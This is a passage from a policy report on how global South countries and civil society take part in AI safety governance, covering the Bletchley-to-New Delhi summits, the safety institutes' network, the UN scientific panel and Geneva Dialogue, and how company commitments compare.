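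Accounts also differ on Kenya's part in the joint tests. Orembo calls it an encouraging first step but says Kenya needs the technical capacity to test models independently. Adan and colleagues classify the same work as "extractive collaboration", their category for projects in which outsiders control the resources and at least part of the design. Both descriptions fit the record, since Kenya's role grew between the two exercises but it still could not decide alone what to test or run the test itself.

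*Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports that speakers at a meeting before India's AI summit debated risk-based and rights-based rules. Risk-based rules weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, while rights-based rules set minimum protections that no benefit can outweigh. For example, a welfare system that wrongly cut off 1 percent of families but paid everyone else faster might be acceptable under risk-based rules, but it would violate rights-based rules if those families had no way to appeal. Many speakers favoured combining the two.

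The speakers also wanted rules that fit each country, and they wanted countries to share safety thresholds and incident reports. Local rules and shared thresholds can conflict. If Kenya and India set different limits on medical errors, a developer has to meet both or leave one market, and a small country has little power to make the developer stay. If the countries agree on one limit, they have more bargaining power, but some communities will have to accept a standard that others wrote.

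## The global South in summits, safety networks and the United Nations

Countries that want a common limit on AI risk need somewhere to agree on it. Since 2023, governments have discussed AI at four global summits, in a network of safety institutes and at the United Nations. Far more countries from the global South take part now than in 2023. But as more countries joined, the meetings focused less on companies' safety decisions. The agreement that most shaped companies' safety frameworks came from one of the smallest meetings.

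### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed its main statement | Civil society | What companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A few invited groups | Publish safety policies and let governments test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A few invited groups | Publish frameworks with thresholds |
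| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Many groups, among more than 1,000 participants | Nothing new on frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, later 91 | Many groups, some with their own sessions | Share data on use and test models in more languages |

The British government invited only about 150 people to Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign the declaration there, and the same three signed the ministers' statement in Seoul.

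The Seoul statement could have given officials from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda a say in deciding when a model is too dangerous. In it, ministers welcomed the companies' promise to publish safety frameworks and agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. The Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

*From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) traces how the summ
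agenda changed. The Bletchley Park summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, the Paris summit added public-interest AI, sustainability and access to infrastructure, and the organisers of the New Delhi summit made AI's practical impact the main subject. Many poorer countries wanted this broader agenda, so the change was partly a success for them. It also meant that they arrived in large numbers after the discussion of thresholds had faded.

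Perrigo (2026) called the New Delhi meeting the largest AI summit ever, with hundreds of thousands of people attending over six days. Attendance is poor evidence of who wrote the outcomes, however. The companies' new promises came from talks led by India's technology ministry, and researchers and campaigners had most of their influence beforehand. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits years of research and advocacy for the promise on languages.

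### What companies promised in New Delhi

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The two commitments are voluntary.

In the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse how people use their systems and publish the findings in anonymous, aggregated form, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. The Indian ministry wanted evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second commitment is to strengthen testing across languages and local contexts, especially in the global South.

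Information about usage would fill a gap, because the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that it is among the things companies disclose least. A health ministry that knew how many people used a chatbot to translate medical instructions into Tigrinya would know what to test first. But a company could keep its promise by publishing only national figures on office work, and the ministry would learn nothing about patients from those.

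Testing in more languages can also overlook what local users need. Bhatia and colleagues note that a health test translated from English might leave out Indian users' questions about tuberculosis, because the disease is much rarer in the West. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took a better approach by building a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who know which words people use and how long an answer they want.

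When the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the commitments, he set no deadline or measure of success and named nobody to check compliance, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows. Bhatia and colleagues warn that companies may treat the promise as a formality. They want companies to publish test results periodically and to tell the communities they consulted what has improved.

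There is little public evidence that the commitments have changed what companies do. Some of the relevant work predates them. In February 2025, Anthropic began publishing data on how people use Claude, and that November OpenAI released a test in twelve Indian languages. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all five foreign signatories belong, acknowledged that tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks were still concentrated in English. A signatory could show whether its own practices have changed by listing the languages it has tested since February 2026, with the results for each.

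### Kenya's seat among the safety institutes

Government safety institutes have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* notes that Kenya was the only African country to join. India has a safety institute but is not a member.

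At the network's first meeting, members agreed on six principles for assessing risk, including transparency and the involvement of many kinds of stakeholders, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. A year later they dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members have since published a list of good practices and open questions for automated testing.

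Membership in the network does not bring access to unreleased models. Orembo points out that institutes get such access through voluntary arrangements with the companies. If OpenAI lets British officials test a model early, Kenya gains no right to see it. Kenya gained experience and contacts from the first joint multilingual tests but no special access to a frontier model, because the network used models that anyone could download.

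Orembo thinks countries outside the network can't shape the safety agenda and miss the opportunity to test foreign systems. The second disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, because any government with the staff can buy access to a released model and test it in its own languages. Countries outside the network do lack access before release, but Kenya, which is a member, seems to lack it too.

Kenya's prominence has a drawback for the rest of Africa. Kenya signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul and belongs to the institutes' network, and France involved it in AI discussions around the 2026 G7 summit, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Hosts can say that Africa was present if they keep inviting Kenya, even though nobody in Niger or Eritrea chose Kenyan officials, who have no special knowledge of how a model fails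 in Hausa or Tigrinya.

### A research network and an African institute

Researchers launched their own network at the New Delhi summit. It appeared in the launch event's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders include the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and two Indian organizations, Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras.

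Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued at the launch that many countries were unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that local organisations could find risks that laboratories miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records examples from other speakers. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates word for word as "thrown away water". A model that took this literally could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub worried that a farming assistant with a male voice could lead to violence against women in some households. Her example is hypothetical, but a test designer in San Francisco would be unlikely to think of it.

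The network planned five projects for its first year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on labour markets
- a study of whether AI tools give health workers what they need

The third project could have the most influence on companies. Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government creates a penalty when it refuses to buy an untested medical chatbot, and the other projects would supply the tests it needs.

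Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said that careful work with one community takes time, which makes it hard to scale to thousands of languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras added that other networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN. He warned that small organisations could spend much of their time attending each other's meetings, and urged them to choose problems that need work across borders.

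Orembo wants a regional safety institute that operates through the African Union. Most African countries could not afford a sophisticated institute of their own, but together they could share scarce experts. The institute would build on the Union's existing data policy and AI strategy, and civil society groups would have a formal role because they often see harms before officials do. It could also test AI systems in languages that cross borders, such as Swahili and Hausa, once instead of several times.

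An institute representing a whole continent would still need a company's permission to see a model before release, but it might get that permission more easily than Kenya has, particularly if governments agreed to use its findings when buying AI. It would also have to decide which countries' languages to test first, and large members such as Nigeria would probably have an advantage.

### How the UN chose its scientists

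The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General issued an open call for candidates, as IISD reported, and then proposed 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. Under the resolution, panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Selection must consider geographic and gender balance, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

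Because of the nationality limit, this body separates influence from industrial strength more sharply than any other that works on frontier AI. Americans and Chinese together can hold at most 4 of the 40 seats, or 10 percent, though their countries produced 94 of the 107 notable models, or 88 percent, that Costa Rica's science minister counted for 2025.

But a scientist from Ghana or Peru does not represent that country's government or people, and the panel may only assess evidence, not prescribe policy. For example, it could publicly report dangerous translations into Tigrinya but could not require any developer to fix them.

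### Two days in Geneva

Any UN member can attend the Dialogue, and 163 countries sent delegations to the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). More than 3,000 people from governments and over 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift power from the usual Western governments.

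The session on safety lasted just under three hours. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, their statements alone would have taken more than eight hours. The organisers cut off microphones when time ran out. They called Botswana and Togo, but neither delegate came forward. The quotations here come from *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript that the United Nations made with speech recognition, so small errors are likely.

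Geetha Raju, a researcher at IIT Madras, was due to speak about reporting AI incidents but could not attend because she could not get a visa at such short notice. The colleague who read her statement said this showed how hard it was for people from the "Third World" to take part. Raju's proposal also aimed at inclusion, through a system that people at the grassroots could use to report harm.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister and co-chair of the session, argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because those with the most computing power also influence which risks and languages are measured. She asked countries to agree on five things before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing in many languages. Countries could then move towards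 accepting each other's tests and audits, so that a small country would not have to repeat an assessment it trusted.

Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and firms were setting the standards for trustworthy AI. The delegate wanted the UN to develop safety norms, with all nations participating equally, and warned against compatibility being used to bind everyone else to the rules of a few. Pakistan also asked for help building the capacity to test systems, since "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess".

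South Africa's delegate called for better coordinated, adaptive and inclusive governance, and Orembo reports a demand for frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. South Africa also warned that pursuing digital sovereignty could leave countries with isolated and uneven rules. Brazil, by contrast, stressed each state's right to regulate in its own way.

These positions overlap but partly conflict. Costa Rica's plan would make it easier for a test carried out in Britain to count in Pakistan, but Pakistan might object if it had no part in designing the test. Bangladesh opposed standards "developed by a few and applied to many", but it also asked for binding legal obligations, which need some common text.

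Orembo criticises the organisers for framing the safety session around the compatibility of national rules, which led delegates to discuss how to connect their systems and spend little time on what safety means. A country that considers wrongful welfare cuts a safety problem gains little from compatible tests for bioweapons.

The co-chairs later published a summary with four points of agreement, none of which places a duty on companies. The points concern AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

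Two months later, Bogantes Zamora and her co-chair for the session, Finlay, went further. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argued that companies should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also proposed a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, to pay for participants from poorer countries. The fund would help people who can get a visa but can't afford a hotel in Geneva, though money would not have solved Raju's problem without earlier invitations.

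They suggest that common safety rules start from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. This would save time, but the UN's work would then start from documents written mostly by rich countries and companies, which was Pakistan's complaint.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

Smaller groups have moved faster than the UN. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

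Shared warnings could be useful to a ministry in Dhaka if they reached it. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry had said in Geneva that when a system fails in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere hear about it before it fails again. An alert system run by six countries would leave most of this problem unsolved unless they agreed to warn everyone.

Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about halfway to his deadline. The EU needed more than nine months to draft its code of practice, even though it already had a law that set out the code's purpose. A year is probably enough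 for a statement of principles, but not for enforced thresholds that 193 governments accept.

### What should come first?

People who speak for the global South want very different things from a safety framework. Many governments put access and development first. Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh said in Geneva that the global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take part meaningfully (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). The New Delhi declaration likewise covers economic growth and wider access to AI resources.

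Two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, reject much of that approach. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argues that communities in the South supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have no power over it. The coalitions make five demands: end this extraction, hold companies accountable along the whole supply chain, share the benefits of data fairly, invest in public computing power, and apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". That principle comes from climate negotiations and holds that all countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem and can better afford to fix it should do more. In AI safety, it might mean that American and Chinese developers pay for tests in languages such as Hausa.

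More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A moratorium would reduce model risk for everyone while it lasted. It would do little about a biased credit score or a bad translation from a model already in use, and better models might have fixed some of those errors. A government that wants cheaper and more capable AI would probably oppose a moratorium.

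Some of these demands are compatible. For example, public computing power could serve both Indian start-ups and African safety testers. But the demand for faster access to the newest models conflicts with the demand to stop building them.

The groups also campaign separately. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from the second half of 2026. One, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mostly from the global South. Another, on the pace of development, had 1,386, all employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories of all four recognised the need for independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. The employees addressed theirs to the US government, which can regulate their employers. Campaigners in Nairobi or Delhi do not have a government with that power, so they would gain a lot from allies among the companies' staff.

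### Can governments speak for affected communities?

Equal participation among nations, which is Pakistan's ideal, would not make the people within each nation equal. A government can speak for its citizens when both face the same outside danger, such as a model that helps criminals attack a national bank. Its claim to speak for them is weaker when it runs the harmful system itself. An Indian diplomat, for example, would have little reason to tell a meeting in Geneva about the family in Telangana who wrongly lost their ration card. Officials who hope to attract AI investment may also be reluctant to discuss what data workers earn.

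Governments nonetheless have powers that nobody else has, such as passing laws, refusing to buy a product and signing agreements that outlast a conference. Some also raise uncomfortable subjects. Brazil's delegate said people must keep control over AI in areas including public services, credit and employment, and asked for independent audits and due diligence by governments as well as companies.

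Civil society groups fill part of the gap, but they are also unelected, and those that reach Geneva tend to have funding, English speakers and staff with passports that make travel easy. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, suggested during the session that incident reports record the people harmed as well as the model, so that investigators can later find them and put things right. This more direct route could let a family in Telangana be heard without a delegate. Local assemblies like those the Citizens' Track proposes could add the views of people who have not yet been harmed.

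### Which of these bodies can change a company's framework?

The Seoul summit is the only one that has clearly led companies without a safety framework to publish one. Their promise was unusually precise because it named the companies, the document they had to publish and the deadline, which was the next summit. Anyone could therefore count who had kept it. The signatories in New Delhi made no commitment that outsiders can check in the same way.

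Companies also respond to powerful hosts. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the developers that agreed to ten principles. The negotiations took about two months and began when King Charles III invited people to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which focuses on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). At its own conference in July, China called on leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently and build in guardrails (World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026)). Companies have commercial and political reasons to please Washington, London or Beijing that do not apply to Lomé.

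The UN and the network of AI safety institutes have no power over developers' frameworks, but they can give evidence and publicity to those who do. India has more leverage than most countries because of the size of its market, and it used this to bring the leading developers to a summit. Next time it could ask for more precise promises, such as a list of tested languages by a fixed date. Smaller countries would have to buy or regulate jointly to get the same attention.

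The Dialogue could also use the Seoul signatories' promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in their decisions about risk. Delegates to the New York session could ask all twenty companies to answer in writing beforehand, then publish the replies and a list of the companies that did not reply.
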